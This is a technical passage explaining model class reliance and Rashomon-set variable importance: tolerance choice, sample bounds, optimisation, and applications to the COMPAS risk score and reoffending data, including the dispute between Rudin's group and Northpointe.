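$$MCR_-(\epsilon)=\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}MR(f),\qquad MCR_+(\epsilon)=\max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}MR(f).$$

The best model in the class would be the natural reference, but nobody knows which one that is. Fisher and colleagues suggest using either an existing rule, such as an emergency room's flowchart for predicting injury severity, or a model trained on a separate part of the data. A reference worse than the best model raises the cutoff, which can add models to the set but not remove any.

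### The range in the small example

Take the class of all linear models $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, with $x_1+x_2$ as the reference and a tolerance of 0.1. Moving an amount $d$ of weight from $X_2$ to $X_1$ gives the model

$$(1+d)x_1+(1-d)x_2.$$

As in the discussion of derivatives, this shift raises the loss from 1 to $1+0.2d^2$. The model therefore stays in the Rashomon set as long as $0.2d^2\le0.1$, which allows $d$ to reach about 0.71 in either direction. The formula for linear models gives its reliance on $X_1$:

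$$MR=1+\frac{2(1+d)(1+0.9d)}{1+0.2d^2}.$$

This is about 6.1 at $d=0.71$ and about 1.2 at $d=-0.71$. The set also contains models whose weights do not add up to 2, but they widen the range by less than 0.001. The range for $X_2$ is the same.

| Tolerance | Largest shift $d$ | Lowest reliance on $X_1$ | Highest reliance on $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 2.23 | 3.91 |
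| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 5.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.19 | 6.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.33 |

At a tolerance of 0.2, the model $2x_2$ qualifies, and it ignores $X_1$ completely. (A few models in the set use $X_1$ slightly in the wrong direction and have a reliance of 0.99, but Fisher and colleagues cut such ranges off at 1.) With the same data and model class, an analyst who raised the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 would go from reporting that every good linear model uses $X_1$ to reporting that some do without it.

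The conclusion changes at a tolerance of 0.19, because the best model without $X_1$ has a loss of 1.19. This tolerance equals the drop-and-refit importance of $X_1$. Whenever the reference is the best model in the class, a variable's drop-and-refit importance is the smallest tolerance that admits a model without that variable. MCR also measures how much reliance on the variable can vary among models that use it.

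The range is so wide here because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated. If they were independent, a tolerance of 0.1 would give a range of only 2.24 to 3.39.

### What the two ends of the range allow one to conclude

If the minimum is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the variable. Fisher and colleagues advise giving such a variable careful attention during modelling. If the maximum is low, no good model relies on it much, and analysts can discard it with little loss, whichever model they later choose.

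The second conclusion holds because the loss after scrambling $X_1$ is the average loss of many versions of the model, each with $X_1$ fixed at one value from the population. Every version ignores $X_1$, and at least one has a loss no higher than the average. So if the maximum reliance is 1.05, the class contains a model that ignores $X_1$ and has a loss at most 5% above the reference model's. This requires that fixing $X_1$ produce another model in the class, which is true for linear models with a constant term.

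The other two results are weaker. A low minimum means only that at least one good model relies little on the variable, and a high maximum means only that at least one relies on it heavily. The two often occur together when inputs are nearly copies of each other. With a correlation of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, the range for $X_1$ in the small example is 1 to 19.9. Because the maximum is high, discarding both inputs would be risky, even though their conditional and drop-and-refit scores are low.

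MCR also considers only models in the Rashomon set, which all have low loss, whereas drop-and-refit importance can include a poor model. Fisher and colleagues simulated two groups of points, one clustered around the origin and the other spread around a circle. A classifier needs both coordinates to draw a closed curve between the groups. Without $X_1$, it can only draw straight lines, so drop-and-refit importance compares a good classifier with a bad one. The two classifiers in the Rashomon set with the lowest and highest reliance on $X_1$ both had oval boundaries.

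The range doesn't depend on the training algorithm, because membership of the Rashomon set depends only on a model's class and its loss. MCR is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know whether anyone could, even deliberately, build an accurate model that relies heavily on race. But the extremes may mislead a user who wants to know what ordinary training is likely to produce, since ordinary training might never reach them. The 50 networks of de Oña and Garrido, by contrast, show only the solutions that ordinary training tends to reach.

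### The choice of model class

A larger class can only widen the range, and with neural networks and free shuffling the effect can be extreme. In the discussion of correlated inputs, adding two hidden units that almost never respond to real cases raised a network's reliance on $X_1$ from 3 to 14.4. Both units have an output weight of 10, but a tolerance of 0.1 allows weights of about 890, which raise the reliance to about 82,000. Units that respond only to larger differences between the inputs are active even more rarely on real data, so their weights can be larger still. If the class puts no limit on the weights, the maximum reliance is therefore infinite for any positive tolerance.

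Limiting the size of the weights avoids this, and Fisher and colleagues work mainly with classes that have such limits, but the limit can then determine the maximum. They also define a version of MCR based on conditional reliance. The network with weights of 890 has a conditional reliance of only 1.35. For the linear models in the small example, using conditional reliance shrinks the range at a tolerance of 0.1 from 1.19–6.08 to 1.09–1.60.

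### The choice of tolerance

In their own examples, Fisher and colleagues set the tolerance to about 10% of a benchmark loss. This convention makes the tolerance larger when the outcome is noisier. If the noise in the small example had a variance of 4 instead of 1, the lowest possible loss would be 4 and the tolerance would be 0.4. Ignoring $X_1$ would still add only 0.19 to the lowest possible loss, so models that ignore it would qualify.

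*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise in the world causes the Rashomon effect, and *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) says that many relationships fit noisy outcomes almost equally well, especially in finite samples. With a proportional tolerance, however, noise widens the range of importance even when the analyst knows the whole population.

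The analyst still has to use judgement with a tolerance of zero or an absolute cutoff on the loss. Fisher and colleagues consider an absolute cutoff, but the analyst has to choose its value and needs a reference model to make sure that the set is not empty.

Statistical significance is another way to set the threshold. In 2017, Cox and Battey recommended reporting every model not rejected at a chosen significance level, and called these models a confidence set. According to *Post-reduction inference for confidence sets of models* (2025), if a sparse model generated the data, a 95% set contains that model in about 95% of large samples. The set can also show which variables can substitute for each other. In one example, 78% of the models that lacked a certain variable contained a particular other variable, and only 1% of all models had neither.

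The two approaches lead to very different tolerances. Fisher and colleagues point out that the profile likelihood interval, a standard confidence interval, is also a range over a Rashomon set. In the small example with normal noise, the 95% interval corresponds to a tolerance of $3.84/n$ for squared loss, which is about 0.004 with 1,000 cases. A tolerance of 0.1 would correspond to only about 38 cases.

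With 1,000 cases, a tolerance of 0.1 keeps many models that the data clearly rule out as the best. That is appropriate for studying which models a lender might reasonably use, since lenders may accept slightly worse predictions for a simpler model. But it makes the range less suitable for expressing uncertainty about the process that produced the data, because that uncertainty should shrink as the sample grows.

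Papers that use Rashomon sets for other purposes choose the tolerance differently. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) studies how an algorithm can decide which cases people should label next, and chooses the tolerance by accuracy on held-out data. In one example, the average accuracy of the models in the set rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then fell. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to choose the highest tolerance they can accept, since a larger set offers more alternatives. It gives the size of the set as $B^N$, where $B$ rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at high tolerance. With $N=100$, raising $B$ from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the number of models from about 14,000 to 83 million.

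Neither rule was designed to measure importance. For that purpose, it seems best to report the range at several tolerances, as in the table above, so readers can see where a conclusion changes.

### Estimating the range from a sample

Analysts know a model's loss and reliance only from a sample. The natural estimate of the range, $\widehat{MCR}$, uses these sample values. It can be wrong because chance may exclude a good model from the sample's Rashomon set or include a bad one, and because each model's measured reliance has its own error. Fisher and colleagues derived two kinds of bound to account for these errors.

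The outer bound limits how far the true range can extend beyond the estimate. It uses a wider tolerance,

$$\epsilon_{\text{out}}=\epsilon+2B_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the largest possible difference between a model's loss and the reference's loss on a single case. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$MCR_+(\epsilon)\le\widehat{MCR}_+(\epsilon_{\text{out}})+Q_{\text{out}}.$$

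The term $Q_{\text{out}}$ allows for error in the measured reliance, and it shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A similar bound holds for the minimum. The proof for the maximum involves only one model, the one with the highest reliance in the population's Rashomon set. That model doesn't depend on the sample, so its measured loss is unlikely to be far from its true loss. The wider tolerance therefore very probably keeps it in the sample's set, however complex the class is.

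The outer bound does not show whether the estimated range is too wide. A flexible class may contain models that rely heavily on $X_1$ and fit this particular sample by luck. The inner bound guards against them with a stricter tolerance:

$$\epsilon_{\text{in}}=\epsilon-2B_{\text{ref}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\mathcal N/\delta)}{2n}}-2r.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$MCR_+(\epsilon)\ge\widehat{MCR}_+(\epsilon_{\text{in}})-Q_{\text{in}}.$$

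This time, the proof must show that the set contains no bad models, so it needs a limit on the complexity of the class. That limit is $\mathcal N$, the number of models needed so that every model in the class has a loss within $r$, on average, of the loss of one of them. If the estimates at $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ are close, the estimate at $\epsilon$ is unlikely to be far wrong in either direction.

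Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting intervals are "impractically large". For example, if classifiers are known to have an error rate of at least 10%, their reliance can't exceed 10. With 1,000 cases and $\delta=0.05$, the outer bound widens the tolerance from 2 to 11 percentage points and adds 3.75 to the maximum reliance. Even with 100,000 cases, it adds 0.53. Fisher and colleagues therefore use the bounds only to justify $\widehat{MCR}$ as a reasonable estimate.

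They compute intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates fresh samples by drawing cases from the data with replacement. They calculate the minimum and maximum reliance in each of 500 such samples. The interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the minimums to the 97.5th percentile of the maximums.

Such resampling can also show how unstable the range is. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 cases. The number of models in the Rashomon set varied from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured reliance as a difference, so 0 means no reliance. For one variable, the range was −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. An analyst would conclude from the first sample that some good models do not rely on the variable, but from the second that all of them do. With so few cases,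 a range reported without an interval around it can be misleading.

### From the good models to the process that made the data

Breiman had warned in 2001 that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. His warning also applies to a range over many models. To draw conclusions about $f_0(x)$, the true average of $Y$ for given inputs, Fisher and colleagues need the class to contain at least one good model that relies on the variable exactly as much as $f_0$ does. This condition is weaker than requiring the class to contain $f_0$ itself, but it can still fail.

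They tested it on simulated data with two correlated inputs and the outcome

$$Y=x_1+2x_2-\gamma(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\text{noise},$$

where a larger $\gamma$ means more curvature. They then used only linear models, so the class was wrong whenever $\gamma$ was above zero. The tolerance was 10% of the noise variance, and the samples had 400 or 800 cases. For comparison, they also computed standard bootstrap intervals, which train a single linear model on each resample.

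The MCR intervals contained the true reliance at least 95% of the time up to $\gamma=0.3$, where the standard intervals had already begun to fail. From $\gamma=0.4$, both failed. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. At least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals contained the population's MCR, so the failures came mostly from the model class, which no longer had a good model with the true reliance.

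The MCR intervals were typically two to four times as wide as the standard ones, and wider intervals allow for more error of any kind. The experiment doesn't show whether widening the standard intervals by the same factor would have worked as well. The limit of 0.3 applies only to this equation and tolerance.

A wrong class can also produce a narrow range that is completely wrong. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

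$$Y=X_1^2+X_2+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. The true function has a reliance of 5 on $X_1$. But $X_1$ has no correlation with either $Y$ or $X_2$, so scrambling it leaves the loss of every linear model unchanged. MCR for linear models is therefore exactly 1 to 1 at every tolerance. Nothing about this range would alert the analyst, and more data would only confirm it. The large loss of the linear models might, if the analyst compared it with that of a more flexible model.

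The results are more encouraging when the class of models is right. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) used simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 correlated variables, few of which affected the outcome. It collected the 1,000 best logistic regressions that used few variables and plotted the lowest and highest reliance on each variable across them. The variables with high reliance closely matched those that affected the outcome.

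Such inferences assume that a set of models that approximates the true process well in loss also approximates it well in importance. Donnelly and colleagues, who state this assumption in general form, argue that it is realistic for linear models and for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each variable. It is much less safe for neural networks under free shuffling, as the example with a reliance of 82,000 shows.

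Even a flexible enough class of models contains only functions of the measured variables. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) show the consequences on loan-default data in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. When the only input was the share of a borrower's credit accounts that carry a balance, the interval for its importance excluded zero. As they added other inputs, the interval came to include zero. Another input, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, remained significant.

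They widen the tolerance. Fixing the unmeasured variables at any one value turns the true function into a function of the measured variables alone, and each value gives a different function. If the model class contains all these functions, and the analyst can name an upper bound on their losses, then the set of models with loss no greater than that bound also contains them all. A further margin allows for sampling error and for any penalty on complex models. Permutation importance needs an additional correction because it also depends on how the unmeasured variables are distributed. In partly simulated data, the resulting bounds were narrow enough to be useful.

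The analyst can't get the maximum loss from the data and has to judge how much the missing variables could matter. Suppose nobody measured $X_2$ in the small example. The best linear model is then $1.9x_1$, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the reliance on $X_1$ ranges from 5.7 to 7.5, but it is 3 for the true function of both variables. Fixing $X_2$ at $u$ gives the function $x_1+u$, whose loss is $2+u^2$. To cover values of $X_2$ between −2 and 2, the analyst must accept losses up to 6. A model that always predicts the average of $Y$ has a loss of 4.8, so it is also within this limit, and the minimum reliance falls to 1.

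## 2019: computing the range, and its use on a criminal risk score

In the small example, a formula gives the range of reliance because each model has only two weights. Most model classes contain infinitely many models with far more weights, so an analyst can't list the good ones. Finding each end of the range is instead an optimisation problem. The lower end is the smallest ratio of switched loss to original loss among all models with a loss below the cutoff, and the upper end is the largest.

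Trying out many good models shows only that the range is at least a certain width, because each model's reliance lies somewhere inside it. To claim that no good model relies on race more than a certain amount, an analyst needs a guarantee that also covers models nobody has tried. Fisher and colleagues obtain one by replacing the ratio with a series of weighted sums, which are easier to minimise.

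### A line with no models below it

Each model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its original loss on the horizontal axis and its switched loss on the vertical axis. Its reliance is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. In the small example, the network $x_1+x_2$ is at (1, 3) and has a slope of 3, while $0.5x_1+1.5x_2$ is at (1.05, 1.6) and has a slope of 1.52. The good models lie to the left of a vertical line at the cutoff $c$, which is the reference model's loss plus the tolerance. The lower end of the range is the smallest slope among them.

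To find it, choose a weight $\gamma$ and minimise

$$\gamma\,e_{\text{orig}}(f)+e_{\text{switch}}(f)$$

over the whole class, ignoring the cutoff. Call the minimum $h$. Models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line that slopes downwards, and no model in the class lies below the line for $h$. For a good model, dividing by the original loss gives

$$MR(f)\ \ge\ \frac{h}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}-\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{h}{c}-\gamma,$$

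as long as $h$ is not negative. One minimisation therefore yields a bound that every good model must obey.

Some values of $\gamma$ give a better bound than others. A larger $\gamma$ puts more emphasis on the original loss, so the minimising model predicts better. Fisher and colleagues prove that the bound is best at the smallest $\gamma$ for which the minimising model still meets the cutoff. A binary search finds this value by repeatedly halving an interval. For the linear models of the small example, with a cutoff of 1.1 and a search between 0 and 8, the first four steps are:

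| $\gamma$ | Minimising model | Its loss | Lower bound on reliance | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.32x_1+1.67x_2$ | 1.092 | 1.191 | Lower $\gamma$ |
| 2 | $0.20x_1+1.78x_2$ | 1.126 | 1.177 | Raise $\gamma$ |
| 3 | $0.26x_1+1.72x_2$ | 1.107 | 1.192 | Raise $\gamma$ |
| 3.5 | $0.29x_1+1.70x_2$ | 1.099 | 1.193 | Lower $\gamma$ |

The last model meets the cutoff and has a reliance of 1.196, so the true minimum is between 1.193 and 1.196. If a minimising model's loss equals the cutoff exactly, the bound equals that model's reliance and the search ends.

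Each minimum also gives a valid bound at every other tolerance, though usually a looser one. For example, with $\gamma=3.5$ and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound is 1.42, while the true minimum is 1.52.

### Why the upper end is harder

When $\gamma$ is zero or positive, minimising the weighted sum is ordinary training on a larger data set. This set contains the $n$ real cases, each with weight $\gamma/n$, and the $n(n-1)$ mixed cases that take their value of $X_1$ from another case, each with weight $1/(n(n-1))$. Any training method that accepts weighted cases will work. If the original training problem is convex, meaning that its loss surface is bowl-shaped with no false minima, the new one is convex too.

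The search could need a negative $\gamma$, but for many classes it doesn't. At $\gamma=0$, the training data consist only of mixed cases, in which $X_1$ is useless. In the small example, the minimising model is $1.9x_2$, the best model without $X_1$. Its loss of 1.19 is above the cutoff, so $\gamma$ has to be positive. If it had met the cutoff, there would be a good model that ignores $X_1$, and the lower end would be 1 or slightly less. The same argument works for any class in which useless information doesn't improve the best predictions.

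For the upper end, the analyst has to look for models that predict well on real cases and badly on mixed ones. This means minimising

$$e_{\text{orig}}(f)-g\,e_{\text{switch}}(f)$$

for some positive $g$. If the minimum is $h\ge0$, every good model satisfies

$$MR(f)\le\frac{1-h/c}{g}.$$

In the small example, $g=0.04$ gives $h=0.832$ and an upper bound of 6.09, close to the true maximum of 6.08. But subtracting one bowl-shaped function from another doesn't always give a bowl-shaped function. The result can have several low points, and a training algorithm may settle in one that isn't the lowest. It can also fall without limit, as it does here when $g$ is above 0.1.

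For convex losses, Fisher and colleagues suggest branch and bound, which divides the space of possible weights into small regions. In each region, it replaces the subtracted convex function with a linear function that matches it at the corners. This makes the region's problem convex, with a minimum no higher than the true minimum there. The algorithm discards regions that can't contain the overall minimum and subdivides the most promising one. Stopping early still gives a valid range, though it may be much too wide. The method can be very slow when there are many weights.

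### Which model classes are solved

Linear models with squared loss avoid this trouble, because both losses are quadratic functions of the coefficients, so linear algebra gives the exact minimum or shows that there is none. If the analyst also limits the size of the coefficients, the problem is to minimise a quadratic function under one quadratic constraint, and reliable methods exist for this even when the function is not convex. A shortcut for calculating the switched loss of a linear model makes computing time grow in proportion to $n$ rather than to the number of pairs.

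Kernel models extend this to curves and interactions. They predict from a case's similarity to a fixed set of reference cases $d_1,\dots,d_R$:

$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_{i=1}^{R}\alpha_i\,k(x,d_i).$$

The similarity function $k$ can be curved, but the prediction is linear in the weights $\alpha_i$, so the losses are again quadratic in the weights. Fisher and colleagues rate the difficulty of each problem as follows:

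| Model class | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models with squared loss, with or without a limit on the coefficients | Highly tractable | Highly tractable |
| Kernel models with squared loss | Moderately tractable | Moderately tractable |
| Classes in which useless variables don't improve predictions | Moderately tractable | Potentially intractable |
| Other classes with a convex training problem | Potentially intractable | Potentially intractable |

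The 2019 paper left neural networks as an open problem. The guarantee depends on knowing the minimum of the weighted sum, or a value it can't fall below. Training a network produces a low value of the sum, but another network might have a lower one, which would make the bound false. The networks found this way are still useful as examples, and approximate searches from 2022 onwards built on that.

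### Ranges for a secret risk score

Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a commercial product that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges in the United States see such scores when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe (part of Equivant since 2017), keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

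Without the formula, nobody outside the company can scramble an input to COMPAS and see how the score changes. The study therefore estimated how much a model could rely on race and sex and still predict the COMPAS score well. The outcome $Y$ was the score for violent crime, not whether the defendant committed a violent crime.

The data covered 3,373 defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian. The five inputs were divided into an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony) and an "inadmissible" group (race and sex). The researchers used 500 defendants as the reference cases of the kernel models and to determine the similarity function, the limit on the weights and the reference model. They set the tolerance at 10% of the cross-validated loss on these 500, and used the other 2,873 defendants to compute the estimates.

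| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Loss after removal and retraining, divided by original loss | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Range over all good models | 1.00–1.56 | 1.77–3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00–1.73 | 1.62–3.96 |

A model trained without race and sex predicted the score slightly better on the held-out defendants, which suggests that with only 500 training cases these inputs mostly added noise. This result and the reference model's reliance of 1.09 describe particular models, so only the range supports the claim that scrambling race and sex together raises the loss by at most 56% for every model in the class within the tolerance.

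Fisher and colleagues concluded that the COMPAS score relies on race and sex only modestly, if at all, and less than on the admissible variables. The estimated ranges for the two groups of variables don't overlap, which supports the comparison, but the bootstrap intervals overlap between 1.62 and 1.73, so the evidence is less clear than the ranges alone suggest. They also state that a true reliance on the admissible variables below 1.77 would be hard to reconcile with the data, but their own bootstrap interval puts that limit at 1.62.

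### The assumption about COMPAS itself

These ranges describe kernel models that imitate COMPAS. To apply them to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues assume that at least one good model in the class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies (variables statistically related to race or sex that can stand in for them). They make the same assumption for the admissible group. This assumption is weaker than assuming that COMPAS is a kernel model, but only someone with the COMPAS formula could check it.

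Taken literally, the assumption is undefined when reliance is a ratio, because COMPAS predicts its own score without error and its original loss, the denominator, is therefore zero. One fix is to measure how much the average COMPAS score among defendants with the same five recorded characteristics relies on race and sex. The assumption then becomes that the class contains a good model with the same reliance as this average, which is plausible for flexible kernel models. But the average can treat proxies very differently than COMPAS does.

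Suppose a risk score is the sum of a recorded variable $A$ and an unrecorded answer $P$ about employment. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, $A$ is unrelated to the other variables, and $P$ has a correlation of 0.5 with race. The best prediction of the score from $A$ and race has a reliance of 1.67 on race. If the correlation is only 0.2, the reliance falls to 1.08, even though the score depends on $P$ just as much. A low reliance on race is therefore evidence that race has little to do with the score once $A$ is known, but it doesn't show how heavily the score depends on the defendant's employment.

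Recorded proxies cause a different problem. If police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, the number of prior offences partly reflects race. A model that uses priors then relies less on race itself, and scrambling race may not increase the model's error even if average scores differ greatly between the groups. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanour convictions can be both a reasonable predictor of risk and a proxy for race. Their finding of a modest role at most depends on counting priors as admissible. Someone who objects to that would have to move priors to the inadmissible group and recompute the ranges.

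The limit on the weights also affects the result by capping reliance on the admissible variables at 3.61. This upper end of the range is the highest reliance of any model in the class, however poorly it predicts, so a larger tolerance would not raise it. Fisher and colleagues warn that COMPAS may rely on these variables more than the range indicates. A looser limit on the weights might also raise the figure of 1.56 for race and sex.

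### The dispute over what COMPAS uses

Cynthia Rudin, one of the inventors of MCR, also tried to reconstruct the formula directly, with Wang and Coker, in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which gives the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales covering history of violence, education and work, and past failures to comply with rules. Only the two age variables can lower the score. At any given age, people with no criminal record before the current arrest should therefore have the lowest scores, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone.

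This edge is curved, although it would be straight if the guide's formula were exact. It falls by about 0.2 points per year up to age 22 and by less than 0.03 per year after 48. Rudin and colleagues subtracted the curve from every score, then used four kinds of model to predict the remainder using criminal history, with and without race. For the violent score, leaving out race raised the squared error by only 3 to 7%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

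This contradicts ProPublica, whose regression gave race a large and significant coefficient. Rudin and colleagues reproduced that coefficient but attributed it to ProPublica's division of age into three broad bands. Scores fall steeply with age among young people, so broad bands leave much of the effect of age unexplained. Because race is correlated with age in these data, the coefficient for race can reflect that unexplained effect. They also made a Rashomon argument: an accurate model that uses race doesn't prove that COMPAS uses it, because they could always find a model without race that was almost as accurate.

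More surprisingly, they found only a weak dependence on criminal history. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violent score, though nobody outside the company can tell whether the formula or a data error caused this. The range of 1.77 to 3.61 for the admissible variables is consistent with this weak dependence, because that group includes age, which could account for most of the reliance.

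Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quoted and answered their main points:

- **The formula.** Northpointe said that the guide describes the score informally and was never meant to cover transformations of the variables. The researchers answered that the guide prints an equation, and took the reply as a sign that age does enter in a curved form.
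- **Criminal history.** Northpointe objected that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had used charges. With arrests, the researchers found a somewhat clearer relationship and accepted that cleaner data might reveal how COMPAS uses criminal history.
- **Age at first arrest.** Northpointe pointed out that the models supposedly without age still included this variable. The researchers said that they had looked for an effect of it and found none.
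- **Access.** Northpointe said that every agency using its tools can see the variables and the scoring. The researchers replied that defendants can't.

The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. The original article said that COMPAS was based on up to 137 variables. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to an earlier study that gave the same figure, equivant states that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 concern a defendant's needs. In the rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent score uses at most 26 of the 137. Part of the remaining difference may come from counting a subscale built from many questions as one input.

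*Continuing the Conversation On Bias*, by the company equivant, says that race "is not a data element" in COMPAS, and Fisher and colleagues accept that COMPAS doesn't use race explicitly. Whether it uses proxies for race is an open question, and the public data are weakest there. They contain none of the 12 items on education and work, including one on how hard it is for the defendant to find a job paying more than the minimum wage.

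Rudin and colleagues argue that explaining COMPAS from ProPublica's few variables is invalid, because a model will use those variables to make up for the missing ones. The same objection applies to the MCR analysis, which used five variables from the same source. In their own reconstruction, Rudin and colleagues try to avoid this problem by isolating the effect of age, but they assume that the score is a sum of separate terms and that the data include someone with the lowest possible risk at most ages. Outsiders cannot fully check either assumption. An analyst who had the formula and the defendants' answers could scramble each real input and measure how closely the influential ones track race. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

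## From 2019: joint pictures and distributions in place of a range

MCR gives each variable its own range, so it doesn't show how reliance on one variable goes together with reliance on another. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. Compare two processes:

- $Y=X_1+X_2+\text{noise}$, with models of the form $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$
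- $Y=X_1X_2+\text{noise}$, with models of the form $c\,x_1x_2$

If reliance is the difference between the two losses, it is $2b_j$ on input $j$ in the additive process and $2c$ on both inputs in the product process. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range of reliance is 1.37 to 2.63 for each input in both processes. But in the additive process, a good model can have a reliance of 2.63 on $X_1$ and only 2 on $X_2$, whereas in the product process the two reliances are always equal because neither input is useful without the other.

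In the small example, the inputs can replace each other. Their ranges are again identical, from 1.19 to 6.08 as ratios at a tolerance of 0.1, but the model at the top of the range for $X_1$ is at the bottom of the range for $X_2$. The two ranges alone don't rule out a good model that barely relies on either input, although no such model exists.

A range also doesn't show how common the models near its ends are. If an analyst draws pairs of weights uniformly from the Rashomon set of the small example, only about 9% of the models fall in the top fifth of the range, where reliance on $X_1$ exceeds 5.1. These models shift more than 0.5 of weight from $X_2$ to $X_1$.

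### Each good model as a point

Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, proposed keeping all the reliances of each good model together. Each model becomes a point with one coordinate per variable, and the variable importance cloud is the set of these points:

$$\mathrm{VIC}=\big\{\big(MR_1(f),\dots,MR_p(f)\big):\ f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)\big\}.$$

MCR is the extent of the cloud along each axis. A six-dimensional cloud is hard to visualize, so Dong and Rudin draw a flat diagram for every pair of variables. A downward slope means the two variables can replace each other, while an upward slope means that models that rely more on one also rely more on the other. In the small example, the cloud is a thin curved band from (1.19, 6.08) through (3, 3) to (6.08, 1.19).

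For linear models, the weights of the good models fill an ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the variances and covariances of the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated, reliance measured as a difference is proportional to the weight, so the cloud is an ellipsoid too. With an extra loss of $\epsilon$ allowed, and without a penalty on the weights, the reliance on input $j$ lies within

$$\frac{2\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)}\pm2\,|\operatorname{Cov}(X_j,Y)|\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\operatorname{Var}(X_j)}}.$$

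For the additive process this is $2\pm0.63$, the range given above. Correlation between inputs adds products of weights to the formula, which bends the cloud. In that case Dong and Rudin approximate the cloud by an ellipsoid. In their illustrations, the approximation worked well for two inputs with a correlation of 0.2 but was far off at 0.5, so it is worst for the inputs for which a joint picture is most needed. Computing the cloud numerically avoids the problem.

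Logistic regression has no such formula for its good models, so Dong and Rudin sample them:

1. Fit the best model.
2. Draw 500 sets of coefficients from a box around it, and discard those whose loss is above the cutoff. The box should be large enough that about a quarter fail.
3. Fit an ellipsoid to the survivors, enlarge it slightly, draw 500 new sets from it and discard the failures again.
4. Repeat the third step until the ellipsoid is stable.

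Shuffling each variable then gives the coordinates of every surviving model. Ranges estimated from such a sample tend to be too narrow, and the density of the points depends partly on how the analyst sampled the models.

### Race, prior record and coffee coupons

Dong and Rudin applied the method to the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's data. They predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years from six yes-or-no variables, including whether the defendant was black, was under 20 or had a prior offence. For each of the four variables they plotted, at least one good logistic regression didn't rely on it. There were many such models for gender but only a few for prior record, a difference that the lower ends of the ranges don't show.

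Reliance on prior record reached at most about 1.13, and reliance on race at most about 1.05. Among the models that relied most on race, reliance on prior record was only 1.025 to 1.075. The edge of the diagram for these two variables slopes slightly downwards, so a model on that edge that relies less on prior record has to rely more on race to stay as accurate. The diagram for prior record and age has a vertical edge, so reliance on prior record can fall without a rise in reliance on age.

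Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to be important only when prior record is not. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, since even the models that relied most on race still used prior record. They also present the analysis as a reply to ProPublica's claim about COMPAS, but a model of reoffending can't show what COMPAS itself uses.

Another example measures how much worse a model predicts when it avoids a variable. A survey asked drivers whether they would accept a coupon for a coffee shop in various situations. Dong and Rudin suspected that the answers about having no urgent destination were unreliable, because the survey didn't actually put anyone in a hurry. They therefore looked for the logistic regression that relied least on this variable while still predicting well.

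| Variable | Range over good models | Best model | Model with least reliance on "no urgent destination" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19–1.31 | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| No urgent destination | 1.06–1.16 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Shop in the same direction | 1.03–1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Coupon expires in one day | 1.00–1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Driving with friends | 1.00–1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Male | 1.00–1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
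| Sunny | 1.00–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistic loss | | 2,296 | 2,366 |

The model in the last column has a 3% higher loss and relies slightly more on four other variables. A smaller increase in loss may be possible, because the sample may not contain the most accurate model that relies so little on the suspect variable.

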